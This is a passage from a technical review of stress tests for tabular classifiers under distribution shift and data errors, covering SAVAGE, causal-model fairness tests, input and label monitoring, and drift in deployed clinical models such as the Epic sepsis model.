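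SAVAGE describes errors with a dependency graph. Each column has a clean version and a recorded version, and arrows run into the recorded version from everything that affects its errors, including random noise. Another node determines whether a row enters the dataset. Zhu and colleagues state that the graph describes how errors arise, not how the clean variables cause each other. It can represent a hospital losing the records of some test orders, but not a change in which tests doctors order.

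A corruption template consists of a condition, which picks out the rows at risk, and an operation, which deletes a value, flips a label or drops the row. In one example, the template deletes an applicant's repayment record with a probability of 0.95 if the applicant belongs to a minority and the lender rejected the application. The group, the lender's decision and the probability are parameters that the program can vary.

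The search has two levels:

1. Beam search chooses the columns that appear in the condition. It begins with one column at a time, keeps the few most damaging choices, and extends each of them with every other column. It stops when the damage no longer increases or the condition reaches a maximum length.
2. Bayesian optimisation chooses the values, such as an age range and an error probability, for each set of columns. It tries some random settings and separates the most damaging from the rest. It then repeatedly picks a new setting that resembles the first group more than the second.

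The user sets an error budget, which caps the share of rows that SAVAGE may corrupt, and can exclude implausible patterns. Each trial requires training a new classifier, so SAVAGE can search with a fast pipeline and transfer the conditions it finds to a slow one. On 30,000 loan applications, this shortcut kept the total time below 25 minutes for every pipeline tested. Without it, the search for one cleaning program took more than three hours.

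Zhu and colleagues compared SAVAGE with random errors and with data-poisoning attacks, which alter training data deliberately to harm a model. In this test, the task was to predict income from census data, the errors were missing values, and a program called BoostClean tried to repair them. The table gives the ROC-AUC of the resulting classifiers, where 0.5 is no better than chance:

| Classifier | Error budget | Random errors (worst of 100 runs) | Stronger of two poisoning attacks | SAVAGE |
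|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 10% | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| | 30% | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| | 50% | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Neural network | 10% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| | 30% | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| | 50% | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.34 |

Random errors did the same small amount of damage at every budget, even in the worst of 100 attempts. Values below 0.5 mean that the classifier ranked people with high incomes below people with low incomes more often than not. The missing values had reversed the relationship between features and income rather than just hiding it.

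The choice of columns accounts for much of the damage. In a separate test with a 50% budget, Zhu and colleagues replaced beam search with 100 randomly chosen dependency graphs but still optimised the error parameters. For a pipeline that fills missing values with the column's average, the ROC-AUC was 0.80 with the random graphs and 0.39 with beam search.

They also compared SAVAGE with Shades-of-Null, an existing benchmark whose designers created patterns of missing values by hand, based on the importance of features and the correlations between them. On a diabetes dataset, the F1 score was 0.95 with clean data. With a 10% budget, it fell to 0.88 under the hand-designed pattern and 0.81 under SAVAGE's. With a 30% budget, it fell to 0.87 and 0.36, respectively. At 10%, SAVAGE deleted values for diabetic patients with at most two pregnancies and no family history of diabetes, while the hand-designed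 patterns did not depend on the diagnosis.

Methods designed to cope with bad data also failed. Conformal prediction produces intervals that should contain the true value with a chosen probability. When that probability was 80%, the intervals from a version built to tolerate missing values contained the true value only 73.5% of the time after SAVAGE had deleted about a fifth of the values in one column. Fair Sampler, which is meant to keep a classifier fair despite label errors, had an F1 score of 0.20 when a tenth of the labels could be corrupted, compared with 0.32 for an ordinary logistic regression on the same data.

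How worrying these results are depends on whether patterns like SAVAGE's occur in practice. Zhu and colleagues limit the search to conditions that include the label because such errors do the most harm, and they consider this realistic. It sometimes is, since a lender can't observe repayments on loans it refused. They also found that gaps in census tables are largely predictable, which suggests that errors aren't purely random, but predictable gaps needn't be the most harmful ones. To show that the diabetes pattern is realistic, someone would have to explain why a clinic would lose data for exactly those patients. SAVAGE makes that question easy to ask because it reports the pattern in plain conditions that a clinician can read.

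### Searching over causal models

A third kind of search varies the causal model itself. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test whether common advice about fair classifiers, such as leaving out a person's sex, works on similar datasets when it works on one. The paper measures unfairness by the equal opportunity difference (EOD), the gap in recall between two groups.

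For each dataset, their program proceeds in five steps:

1. A discovery algorithm, such as PC, infers a graph in which some lines have no arrowheads.
2. The program lists every way of orienting those lines without creating a cycle.
3. For each graph, Bayesian inference produces 1,000 SCMs whose weights differ slightly but are all compatible with the data.
4. The SCMs generate datasets. The program discards rows that lie too far from the nearest of 100 clusters of real rows.
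5. It trains classifiers with and without the practice and looks for two datasets on which the practice has opposite effects. It concentrates on the pairs of graphs that have disagreed most so far.

The practice isn't robust if the program finds such a pair, and it passes if the program finds none within four hours. The search usually found a contradiction in about five minutes.

On the Adult census dataset, one discovery algorithm did not determine whether gender influences occupation or the reverse. With one orientation, dropping features other than gender raised the EOD by up to 0.15 or lowered it by up to 0.13, depending on which features were dropped. With the other orientation, it always lowered the EOD. Dropping gender itself reduced unfairness in data from some causal models and increased it in data from others.

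Across six datasets and three kinds of classifier, the feature-selection method SelectFpr was the most consistent, but it too failed when the researchers also changed how common the outcome was. Two methods for correcting a finished classifier did poorly. Threshold Optimizer, which uses a different decision threshold for each group, was robust in 5 of 15 combinations of dataset and classifier, and Calibrated Equalized Odds in 2. No logistic regression setting consistently influenced fairness. For example, the option to fit an intercept was among the four most influential settings on five of the six datasets under one causal graph, but on only one under an equivalent graph.

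The sizes of some effects are uncertain because the paper's text and table disagree. For feature selection with SelectPercentile on a bank's marketing data, the text gives changes in EOD of +0.15 and −0.36, but the table gives +0.96 and −0.06. The conclusion that many practices can have effects in either direction doesn't depend on these figures.

It is less clear that causal structure is responsible. As with the two models of test orders and disease, graphs that imply the same independences can generate identical data as long as nothing shifts. With flexible equations and plenty of data, reversing an arrow would therefore make no difference to these fairness tests. The differences must come from the restricted form of the equations, uncertainty about the weights, the discarded rows or chance. In every comparison for SelectFpr, the two datasets came from the same graph with different weights.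 On the heart-disease dataset, which has 297 patients, the filter rejected more than 80% of the generated rows on average, and the remaining rows no longer follow the SCM exactly.

Monjezi and colleagues repeated the feature tests on the original datasets, without causal models, and the EOD never changed by more than 0.09. They conclude that testing on the original data alone makes the practices look more robust than they are. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because the original data give one result per practice, while the search takes the extremes of thousands. A fairer baseline would resample the original rows thousands of times and take the extremes of those results.

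### How the limits decide the answer

The worst case is only as plausible as the limits on the search. For the crude classifier, whose accuracy is 0.73 before any shift, four limits that may all sound moderate give very different results:

| Limit | Sick patients tested | Healthy patients tested | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same shift for everybody, δ from −1 to 1 | 50% or 88% | 12% or 50% | 0.69 |
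| Separate shifts for sick and healthy, λ = 1 | 57% | 43% | 0.57 |
| Worst half of the data | 46% | 54% | 0.46 |
| Worst fifth of the data | 0% | 100% | 0 |

(The first row has two worst cases, one with less testing and one with more.)

Thams and colleagues suggest setting the limits in rounds, with the help of experts. In their example, the classifier that also uses the test result has an accuracy of 75%. With no limits, the worst case is that doctors test only healthy patients, and accuracy falls to 16%. The experts reject this as unrealistic, so the analyst restricts how far testing of the sick can diverge from testing of the healthy. In the new worst case, doctors test nobody, and accuracy is 50%. In the third round, testing must change equally for everybody and can fall by at most 20 percentage points, and the worst accuracy is 69%.

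Each round makes the scenario more believable but also makes the classifier look better. An analyst who wants the classifier to pass could keep tightening the limits until it does. Thams and colleagues would show the experts both the shift and the resulting loss. It might be safer to show them only the testing rates and reveal the accuracy once they have settled on the limits.

Experts can judge a testing rate more easily than a value of δ. When the same shift applies to everyone, each δ corresponds to exactly one overall rate, so the analyst can convert between the two. For example, a fall from 50% to 30% in the toy hospital corresponds to a δ of about −1.05. Past records can supply limits on the rate, such as the lowest and highest rates at comparable hospitals over the last ten years.

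A single limit for several mechanisms needs more care, because it treats equal shifts in log-odds as equally plausible. This is often more sensible than treating equal shifts in probability that way, since adding 0.1 to a probability of 0.6 is a modest change, but adding it to 0.0001 makes the event about a thousand times as common. Equal shifts in log-odds can still differ in plausibility, because a testing policy can change within a week while the share of older women who are bald hardly changes. In the quadratic search, the analyst can account for this by replacing the circular boundary with an ellipse that permits larger shifts in some directions than in others.

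The limits can also determine which classifier a hospital should choose. Thams and colleagues compared a model that uses age and test information with one that uses age alone, whose performance doesn't depend on the testing policy. The age-only model would be safer if any policy were possible, but it did better only when testing fell substantially. With δ limited to between −1.5 and 1.5, the full model had the better worst case.

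*Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) gives similar evidence for regression models, which predict numbers instead of classes. It compares several methods under shifts of increasing strength. Two methods designed for robustness, anchor regression and DRIG, did best when the test data shifted only in directions already present in the training data. When some of the directions were new, both did worse than ordinary least squares.

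Recent work uses different kinds of limits, but they still have to be chosen. For systems that choose actions such as treatments, *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) uses a class of SCMs as the set of plausible distributions. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) reweights a single dataset to imitate new environments and penalises large reweightings instead of forbidding them. How to match the penalty's strength to a particular family of shifts is still an open question.

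## Kinds of failure the tests reveal

A search for the worst shift usually ranks candidates by a single number, such as accuracy. Two shifts that lower accuracy equally can need different remedies, because one may cause more false positives and the other more false negatives. A tester therefore has to check the two error rates separately.

### Three shifts in the toy hospital

The crude classifier goes by test orders alone, and the testing policy starts at σ(−1 + 2Y), as in the simulation by Thams and colleagues. Each of these scenarios changes one mechanism:

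- More testing: the intercept rises from −1 to +1, so doctors order more tests for sick and healthy patients alike.
- Weaker link: the weight of disease halves from 2 to 1, so doctors test fewer of the sick and as many of the healthy as before.
- Rarer disease: prevalence falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the testing policy stays the same.

The table gives the expected results for 1,000 patients:

| | Before | More testing | Weaker link | Rarer disease |
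|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, labelled sick | 366 | 476 | 250 | 146 |
| Sick, labelled healthy | 134 | 24 | 250 | 54 |
| Healthy, labelled sick | 134 | 366 | 134 | 215 |
| Healthy, labelled healthy | 366 | 134 | 366 | 585 |
| Recall | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Specificity | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Precision | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

More testing and a weaker link lower accuracy by almost the same amount. With more testing, 366 of the 390 errors are false alarms, whereas with a weaker link, 250 of the 384 errors are sick patients whom the classifier misses. The hospital could reduce false alarms by requiring a second sign of illness before following up a patient, but if the link had weakened, this would make it miss even more sick patients.

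The rarer disease leaves accuracy unchanged, as in the earlier example of label shift, yet three in five patients labelled sick are now healthy. (Accuracy stays the same only because recall and specificity happen to be equal.)

These patterns differ because the measures depend on different mechanisms. Recall depends on how often doctors test the sick, and specificity on how often they test the healthy. Precision depends on both of these rates and on prevalence. A fall in precision alone therefore suggests that prevalence has changed, while a change in recall or specificity suggests that testing policy has.

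A change in measurement can produce another pattern. If a new records system loses three in ten test orders at random, recall falls to 0.51 and specificity rises to 0.81, but precision stays at 0.73 because the remaining orders are a random sample of the old ones. If the system lost orders only for sick patients, the error rates would look just like those of a weaker link, so error rates can narrow down the possible causes but can't always identify one.

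### How causal direction affects the errors

How a new population affects a classifier's performance depends on whether the features cause the outcome or the outcome causes the features. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) compares the effects on two properties of a model that outputs probabilities. Discrimination is how well the model separates positive from negative cases, as measured by recall, specificity and ROC-AUC. Calibration is how well the probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. In a well-calibrated model, about 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome. Discrimination depends on P(X | Y), the distribution of the features given the outcome, and calibration on P(Y | X).

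In diagnosis, the disease usually causes the features. A change in prevalence is then a label shift, which leaves discrimination unchanged but harms calibration. In the toy hospital, a well-calibrated model based on test orders would give tested patients a 73% risk and untested patients a 27% risk. After prevalence falls to 0.2, the true risks are 40% and 8%.

In prognosis, features such as age usually cause the outcome. When they do, a change in the mix of patients is a covariate shift, and a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated. Discrimination can still change, because patients with a risk near 50% are harder to classify than those with a risk near 0% or 100%.

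van Amsterdam checked part of this theory on 1,170 studies that had tested 342 cardiovascular models on new patients. The relative change in ROC-AUC had a variance about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. However, only 16 of the studies tested diagnostic models. Systematic reviews also find that recall and specificity do vary with prevalence in practice, perhaps because places with less disease also tend to have milder cases.

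Van Amsterdam argues that if neither discrimination nor calibration changes in a new population, the population wasn't different enough to be a real test. Likewise, a tester who sees no change in either on generated data should check whether the scenario altered anything the classifier uses.

The Self Help scenario, in which work interference has less influence on whether employees seek treatment, changes P(Y | X) directly. All eight performance measures that Lafrance and colleagues report for XGBoost worsened. ROC-AUC, for example, fell from an average of 0.86 in the first five samples to 0.76 in the last five. Because all the measures worsened, they give the tester few clues about the cause.

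### What input monitors can detect

Once a classifier is in use, its developers often don't learn the true classes until much later. Many therefore monitor the inputs and investigate when the distribution changes. In the toy hospital, all three scenarios would trigger such an alarm, because disease causes the inputs and both prevalence and the testing policy affect how many patients get a test:

| | Share of patients with a recorded test | Average result among them |
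|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 0.23 |
| More testing | 84% | 0.07 |
| Weaker link | 38% | 0.15 |
| Rarer disease | 36% | −0.10 |
| Lost records | 35% | 0.23 |

The share of patients who are tested is nearly the same in the last three cases, but the average test result differs. In this model, the average result equals the proportion of tested patients who are sick, minus 0.5. That proportion is also the crude classifier's precision, so the hospital could estimate precision without waiting for diagnoses. With several thousand patients, the hospital could tell all these cases apart, as long as the test still worked as before.

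The average result would reveal even the lottery policy, under which sick and healthy patients are equally likely to be tested. The share of patients tested would stay at 50%, but the average result would fall from 0.23 to 0.

Lafrance and colleagues ran three kinds of input monitor on the Self Help data, in which the causal direction is the opposite:

- Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The monitor raises an alarm if any of the 22 input columns exceeds 0.1.
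- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which raises an alarm if a column's p-value is below 0.05.
- Principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses each row into five numbers and reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the relationships between the columns have changed. The alarm threshold is three standard deviations above the average error in the reference data.

None of them reliably warned of the fall in precision. The PCA monitor never raised an alarm. For work interference, the divergence never exceeded 0.013 and the p-value never fell below 0.24.

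This outcome was inevitable because the scenario changes only the equation for treatment, and the causal graph gives treatment no effects. The 22 inputs therefore have exactly the same distribution at δ = −0.5 as at δ = 0, and no monitor that uses only the inputs could have detected the shift. Lafrance and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs are stable by construction. The experiment shows that input monitoring can miss a shift, but it doesn't measure how often real shifts are missed this way. If treatment does affect what people know about their care options, for instance, that input would shift too.

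The Jensen–Shannon monitor raised an alarm at 14 of the 21 steps, all of them false, since the inputs never shifted. Lafrance and colleagues attribute the alarms to sampling noise, pointing out that with 22 columns some are bound to exceed the limit by chance. There was no alarm at baseline (δ = 0), contrary to what they say, and the first came at δ = −0.05. Alarms were more common in the second half of the simulation (9 of 11 steps) than in the first (5 of 10), but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

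Sampling noise may not be the whole explanation. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value for age is below 0.25 at every one of the 21 steps, including δ = 0. This would almost never happen if the generated ages matched the reference data and the comparisons were independent. The mixture of normal distributions that generates ages may not quite fit real ages, or all the steps may share one unusual reference sample. Age is also the only numeric column, so it probably causes many of the Jensen–Shannon alarms. A tester could avoid this problem by measuring the false-alarm rate on unshifted generated data and setting the limit accordingly.

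### Delayed labels

A monitor that compares predictions with true classes can detect the Self Help shift, but only after those classes become known. Lafrance and colleagues simulated a monitor that raises an alarm when precision falls more than five percentage points below its starting value. They assumed 300 people use the system each day, so each step of 500 people takes about 1.7 days.

| Delay before the true class is known | δ at the first alarm |
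|---|---|
| None | −0.15 |
| One week | −0.25 |
| One month | No alarm |
| One year | No alarm |

The delays of a month and a year produce no alarm because the simulation lasts only about five weeks. With a one-month delay, the alarm would come a few days after the simulation ends.

Delayed labels are most dangerous when a shift is fast compared with the delay, so these results depend heavily on the speed of the shift. The influence of work interference on treatment-seeking seems unlikely to halve in five weeks. If the same change took two years, each step would last about 36 days. A one-month delay would postpone the alarm by less than one step. A one-year delay would postpone it by ten steps, to a δ of about −0.40, and precision would already have fallen below the minimum of 0.7 by then.

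A stress test needs no labels from after deployment, but it can't show whether the shift is happening. Lafrance and colleagues recommend using it alongside monitoring, to decide which relationships to watch. For Self Help, an employer could regularly ask a small sample of staff whether they had sought treatment, instead of waiting for everyone's outcome.

### Over-reliance on a proxy

A classifier can also fail because it relies on a proxy, a feature that predicts the outcome only under current conditions. Developers often look for such features with SHAP, which divides each prediction into contributions from the individual features. To calculate a feature's contribution, SHAP estimates how much the prediction changes when the feature's value becomes known, averaged over the orders in which the features could be revealed. The average absolute contribution over many rows measures the feature's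 importance.

Lafrance and colleagues took the five features that SHAP ranked highest for XGBoost and weakened the path from each one to treatment by up to 50%. Only work interference had a breaking point:

| Feature | SHAP importance | Breaking point |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health interferes with work | 2.06 | −0.28 |
| Family history of mental illness | 0.34 | None |
| Knows the employer's care options | 0.29 | None |
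| Employer provides mental health benefits | 0.28 | None |
| Employer provides resources on seeking help | 0.23 | None |

The table doesn't fully support Lafrance and colleagues' conclusion that SHAP can't show which of the important features would cause a failure if their mechanisms changed. SHAP ranked the vulnerable feature first, with an importance six times that of the next one, so a developer who looked at the values would have worried about the right feature. A breaking point for a feature with low importance would be stronger evidence, but they tested none of the other 17 features. They also didn't test what happens when a relationship becomes stronger.

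A more basic limitation of SHAP is that it describes the classifier and not its environment. For the crude classifier, it would attribute every prediction to the test order. That attribution would be correct, but the hospital couldn't learn from it whether its testing policy might change or which errors would follow.

A widely used sepsis model shows how much damage a proxy can do. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a logistic regression from the health-records company Epic, estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 20 minutes. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested it on 77,582 hospital stays, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They compared its performance with and without the predictions it made after doctors had acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or a blood culture:

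| Predictions included | ROC-AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before doctors acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model does no better than chance, and its precision is about the same as the share of all stays with sepsis. It seems to have detected mainly the patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis.

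Early predictions are harder for any model, because there are fewer data and the patients may not be as ill yet. But results from a newer version of the same product suggest the difficulty can be smaller. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that its ROC-AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 at four health systems. When they counted only predictions from before doctors acted, the ROC-AUC fell by at most 0.03. They defined sepsis differently, so the two studies aren't strictly comparable. Wong and colleagues think the first version may have performed poorly partly because it used antibiotics as a predictor.

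The toy hospital shows how a stress test could expose such a proxy. Doctors order no tests before examining patients, so the tester simulates that stage by replacing the equation for O with O := 0. The crude classifier then labels everyone healthy, so its recall is 0.

According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still running the older sepsis model in August 2025. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* examined the model's alerts in two county emergency departments in 2023 and found a median warning time of 0 minutes.

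### Changes after deployment

The sepsis model's weakness was there from the start, but other deployed models have deteriorated because conditions changed. The US Veterans Health Administration uses a logistic regression to estimate the risk that a patient will be hospitalised or die within 90 days. Several of its offices treat the tenth of patients with the highest scores as high-risk. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the scores of more than five million veterans a year and compared them with what happened:

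| | Scores from 2016 | Scores from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Patients hospitalised or dead within 90 days | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Recall | 48% | 48% |
| Precision | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| Accuracy | 89.9% | 89.9% |

The pattern matches the scenario in which the disease becomes rarer. Recall and accuracy stayed the same and ROC-AUC was stable, but precision fell by 4 percentage points. Kolla and colleagues estimate that this meant about 18,300 more false positives. The lower prevalence explains nearly all of the drop in precision. Precision equals recall times prevalence, divided by the share of patients labelled high-risk. If recall and that share are constant, the fall in prevalence alone lowers precision from about 18.2% to 14.4%.

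But the cause was probably different from the one in the toy hospital. The average predicted risk was unchanged, so the recorded features can't explain why fewer patients were hospitalised or died. The outcome seems to have become less likely for patients with the same features, as in Self Help. Kolla and colleagues mention quarantine measures during the COVID-19 pandemic as a possible reason for a fall in hospitalisations.

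An input monitor would have raised an alarm here, but it might have led investigators to the wrong cause. The distributions of 19 inputs, including office visits, telehealth use and laboratory values, had changed considerably. When Kolla and colleagues retrained the model on the 2016 data without these inputs, its performance deteriorated just as much.

The drift also affected a measure of care quality, the share of high-risk patients who receive a palliative care visit. The share itself barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020, but the proportion of those visits that went to false positives rose from 61% to 69%.

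A cancer model at the University of Pennsylvania had the opposite problem. It predicts which patients are likely to die, so that doctors can discuss end-of-life wishes with them in time. *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), led by Ravi Parikh, found that the model identified substantially fewer high-risk patients during the pandemic, possibly because patients had fewer laboratory tests, even though its calibration and overall discrimination barely declined. According to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*, the model became 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die and failed hundreds of times to prompt doctors to have these discussions.

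Less testing has a similar effect in the toy hospital. If the intercept falls from −1 to −2, the crude classifier's precision rises from 0.73 to 0.81, but its recall drops to 0.50. Hospital staff who tracked only false alarms would think the classifier had improved.

Overall measures can also hide a drop in performance on rare outcomes. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* studied research models that predict death after surgery, which happens to about 1% of patients. For the XGBoost models, the trade-off between precision and recall got much worse during the pandemic, while ROC-AUC hardly changed.

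These three studies cover changes in medical practice and in how common an outcome is. Clear evidence of failures caused by changes in measurement is harder to find. Scientific American reports that algorithms can become less effective when hospitals switch laboratory providers, but doesn't describe a specific case.

Differences between populations affect a model's performance even when developers have adapted it to each site. The newer sepsis model had its highest ROC-AUC, 0.92, at MetroHealth in Cleveland, compared with 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University. But at a recall of 60%, its precision was lower in Cleveland (0.20) than in Oregon (0.26), because only 1.8% of the Cleveland patients in the analysis had sepsis, compared with 6.4% in Oregon. The score threshold that gave this recall also ranged from 14 to 37 across the four health systems, so a hospital that copied another's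 threshold could miss far more patients with sepsis than it expected.

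## Comparison with random corruption

A causal stress test starts from a reason why the data might change. In many other robustness tests, the tester instead corrupts existing rows at random and measures how much worse the classifier does on them. Random corruption takes far less work, so a causal model is worth building only if it leads to different conclusions.

### The usual procedures

Testers mostly use four kinds of damage:

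- Gaussian noise: add a random amount to each number in a column. The amount comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s × σ, where σ is the column's own standard deviation and s sets the severity.
- Shuffling or replacement: pick a share of the rows and swap their values in one column among themselves, or replace the values with random draws. Shuffling leaves the column's overall distribution unchanged.
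- Deletion: blank out a random share of the entries.
- Label flips: give a share of the rows a wrong or random class.

*FlagGAM* (2026), which introduces a rule-based classifier, is typical of current practice. It trained several models on clean rows from three datasets, then deleted 25% or 50% of the test entries or added Gaussian noise with s = 0.5. XGBoost's ROC-AUC fell by an average of 0.056 with 50% deletion and 0.036 with noise. The new classifier's fell by an average of 0.039 with 50% deletion and 0.023 with noise.

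Label flips belong in the training rows, where they test how well a method learns from mislabeled examples. *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a tabular foundation model, replaced up to half of the training labels in six datasets with random ones, and the model tended to lose less performance than tree-based methods. Flipping labels in the test rows only makes the scoring inaccurate. With 10% of the test labels wrong, a classifier with an accuracy of 0.73 would score 0.68 with the same predictions.

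Chuah, Kruger and colleagues (2022), in *Framework for Testing Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Classifiers*, proposed an earlier and more systematic version. They built six classifiers using blood samples from 159 children, about half of whom had autism. Each classifier used five substances in the blood. They corrupted the data 1,000 times at each of ten levels of severity. As they replaced more values, accuracy fell in a nearly straight line from above 90% to about 50%, or roughly four percentage points for every 10% of values replaced. They suggest using this line to estimate how much random error a classifier can tolerate. For example, if a classifier starts at 90% accuracy and 80% is acceptable, it could tolerate random values in about a quarter of the entries.

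Chuah and colleagues retrained the classifiers on each corrupted dataset, so their results don't show how an already trained classifier would perform on corrupted inputs. Replacement affected all six classifiers in much the same way, so it revealed little about which were fragile. Gaussian noise produced clearer differences between them. The random forest's accuracy varied most, as Chuah and colleagues had expected, because only two of its five inputs had passed their statistical screening.

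### Rows that could not occur

These procedures usually change each column without regard to the others. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, point out that shuffling can produce retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. They are concerned with feature-importance scores, which analysts often calculate by shuffling a column and recording the drop in accuracy. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) had already argued that such scores can be highly misleading when features depend on each other. The model has to make predictions for combinations that were not in its training data and, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) adds, will probably never occur in use either.

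Lafrance and colleagues likewise object that, in a stress test, a classifier may fail on corrupted rows because the inputs make no sense, and that the tester may mistake this failure for a weakness that matters.

The toy hospital shows how this can happen. Recall that a recorded result of exactly 0 means there was no test. Consider two classifiers:

- The first returns "sick" if a doctor ordered the test and the result is above −1.
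- The second ignores the order column. It returns "sick" if the result is above −1 and isn't exactly 0.

The two classifiers give the same output for every patient who could exist, and both have an accuracy of 0.75. No change in the testing policy could make their outputs differ, because a new order always brings a new result. Shuffling the order column in half of 1,000 rows leaves about 125 patients with a result but no order, and another 125 with an order but no result. The first classifier's accuracy falls to 0.63, entirely because of these 250 impossible rows, while the second's stays at 0.75. A tester would wrongly conclude that the second is much more robust to changes in testing.

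One remedy is to discount implausible rows. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that attacks a classifier with altered rows and gives less weight to alterations that are too large. It adds a penalty if, for example, an altered row belongs to two categories of the same feature at once. These validity rules check each feature separately, so a row with a test result but no order for the test would pass.

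Other work from 2026 tries to preserve the dependencies between features. Borgonovo and colleagues shuffle only the part of a feature that the other features don't predict. *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned causal model to pass each change on to the features that depend on it.

### The same accuracy with different errors

The crude classifier escapes the objection about impossible rows, because it reads only the order column, and both sick and healthy patients can have an order or lack one. For this classifier, shuffling half of the orders has the same effect as allocating tests by lottery to half of the patients. Its accuracy falls to 0.62, about the same as under two of the causal shifts described earlier:

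| | Recall | Specificity | Precision | Accuracy | False alarms per 1,000 | Missed patients per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the orders shuffled | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 192 | 192 |
| More testing | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 366 | 24 |
| Weaker link | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 134 | 250 |

Shuffling splits the errors evenly because it leaves the number of orders unchanged and half of the patients are sick. A hospital that planned its follow-up clinic around the first row would have far too few places if doctors began to test more. A more severe shuffle wouldn't help the hospital prepare, because shuffling can't give more than 50% of patients an order.

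### The head-to-head test

Lafrance and colleagues compared causal drift with random shuffling on XGBoost in their Self Help scenario. Starting from the same generated data, they weakened the influence of work interference on treatment by up to 50% in 20 steps. Separately, they shuffled up to 100% of the work-interference column in 20 steps. At the last step, precision was 0.688 under causal drift and 0.545 under shuffling. They conclude that causal drift produces a different and more realistic kind of failure.

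However, the two scales aren't comparable. The last step compares a relationship at half strength with a column that no longer carries any information about treatment. In the toy hospital, the same comparison gives the crude classifier a precision of 0.65 when the weight of disease is halved and 0.50 when every order is shuffled. That gap is about as large as XGBoost's, although impossible rows don't contribute to it. When only half of the orders are shuffled, precision is 0.62 and most of the gap disappears.

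XGBoost's gap disappears too if we match the two tests by percentage. Recall under shuffling, which Lafrance and colleagues don't list, follows from their precision and F1 scores:

| Link weakened or values shuffled by | Precision, weaker link | Precision, shuffled | Recall, weaker link | Recall, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
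| 30% | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 40% | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Over the ten matched pairs from 5% to 50%, precision averages 0.71 and recall 0.80 with a weaker link, compared with 0.72 and 0.76 with shuffling. Shuffling seems to lower recall slightly more, but this is hardly a different kind of failure. Matching by percentage is also rough, because halving a weight and shuffling half of a column are different operations.

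Shuffling creates some odd respondents. The survey asks people whether their mental health condition, if they have one, interferes with their work, so "no answer" probably often means they have no condition. Shuffling changes some of these people's answers to "often". The matched results don't show that such rows did much extra harm to XGBoost.

Neither way of pairing the steps can show which test is more realistic. That would require data from a real case of drift, such as a later survey in which work interference had become a weaker predictor of treatment, and Lafrance and colleagues had no such data.

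### Structure in real errors

Random corruption also assumes that errors are equally likely in every row. Zhu and colleagues examined this assumption in 398 public census tables, which had more than 1,100 columns with gaps. For each of these columns, they used the other columns to try to predict whether a value was missing. The F1 score was above 0.9 for 91% of the columns, and they conclude that most gaps are systematic.

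An F1 score has to be compared with a baseline, though. If more than about 82% of a column is missing, a program that always guesses "missing" scores above 0.9 without finding any pattern. Even so, purely random gaps are unlikely to explain the result unless most of the columns were nearly empty. There are also reasons to expect gaps to follow patterns. In Zhu and colleagues' medical example, a "low-risk" flag in a patient's record leads to fewer laboratory tests, and the flag is related to insurance status and demographics. Deleting results at random would spread the gaps over all patients, which helps explain why the patterns that SAVAGE searched for did much more damage than random ones.

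Newer software can produce structured errors as well as random ones. The Python package tab-err inserts typos, outliers, missing values and values in the wrong unit. *CURED* (2026), a demonstration program that uses tab-err, lets the user place errors at random, according to the values in another column, or according to the values in the affected column itself. For example, a laboratory might lose results at random, lose more of them for patients in one ward, or lose the highest ones because they exceed the machine's range.

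A tester still has to know which pattern of errors to expect. *MechDetect* (2025) offers a way to infer the pattern from data and notes that surprisingly few studies have examined how errors in tables arise.

### When random corruption is the right test

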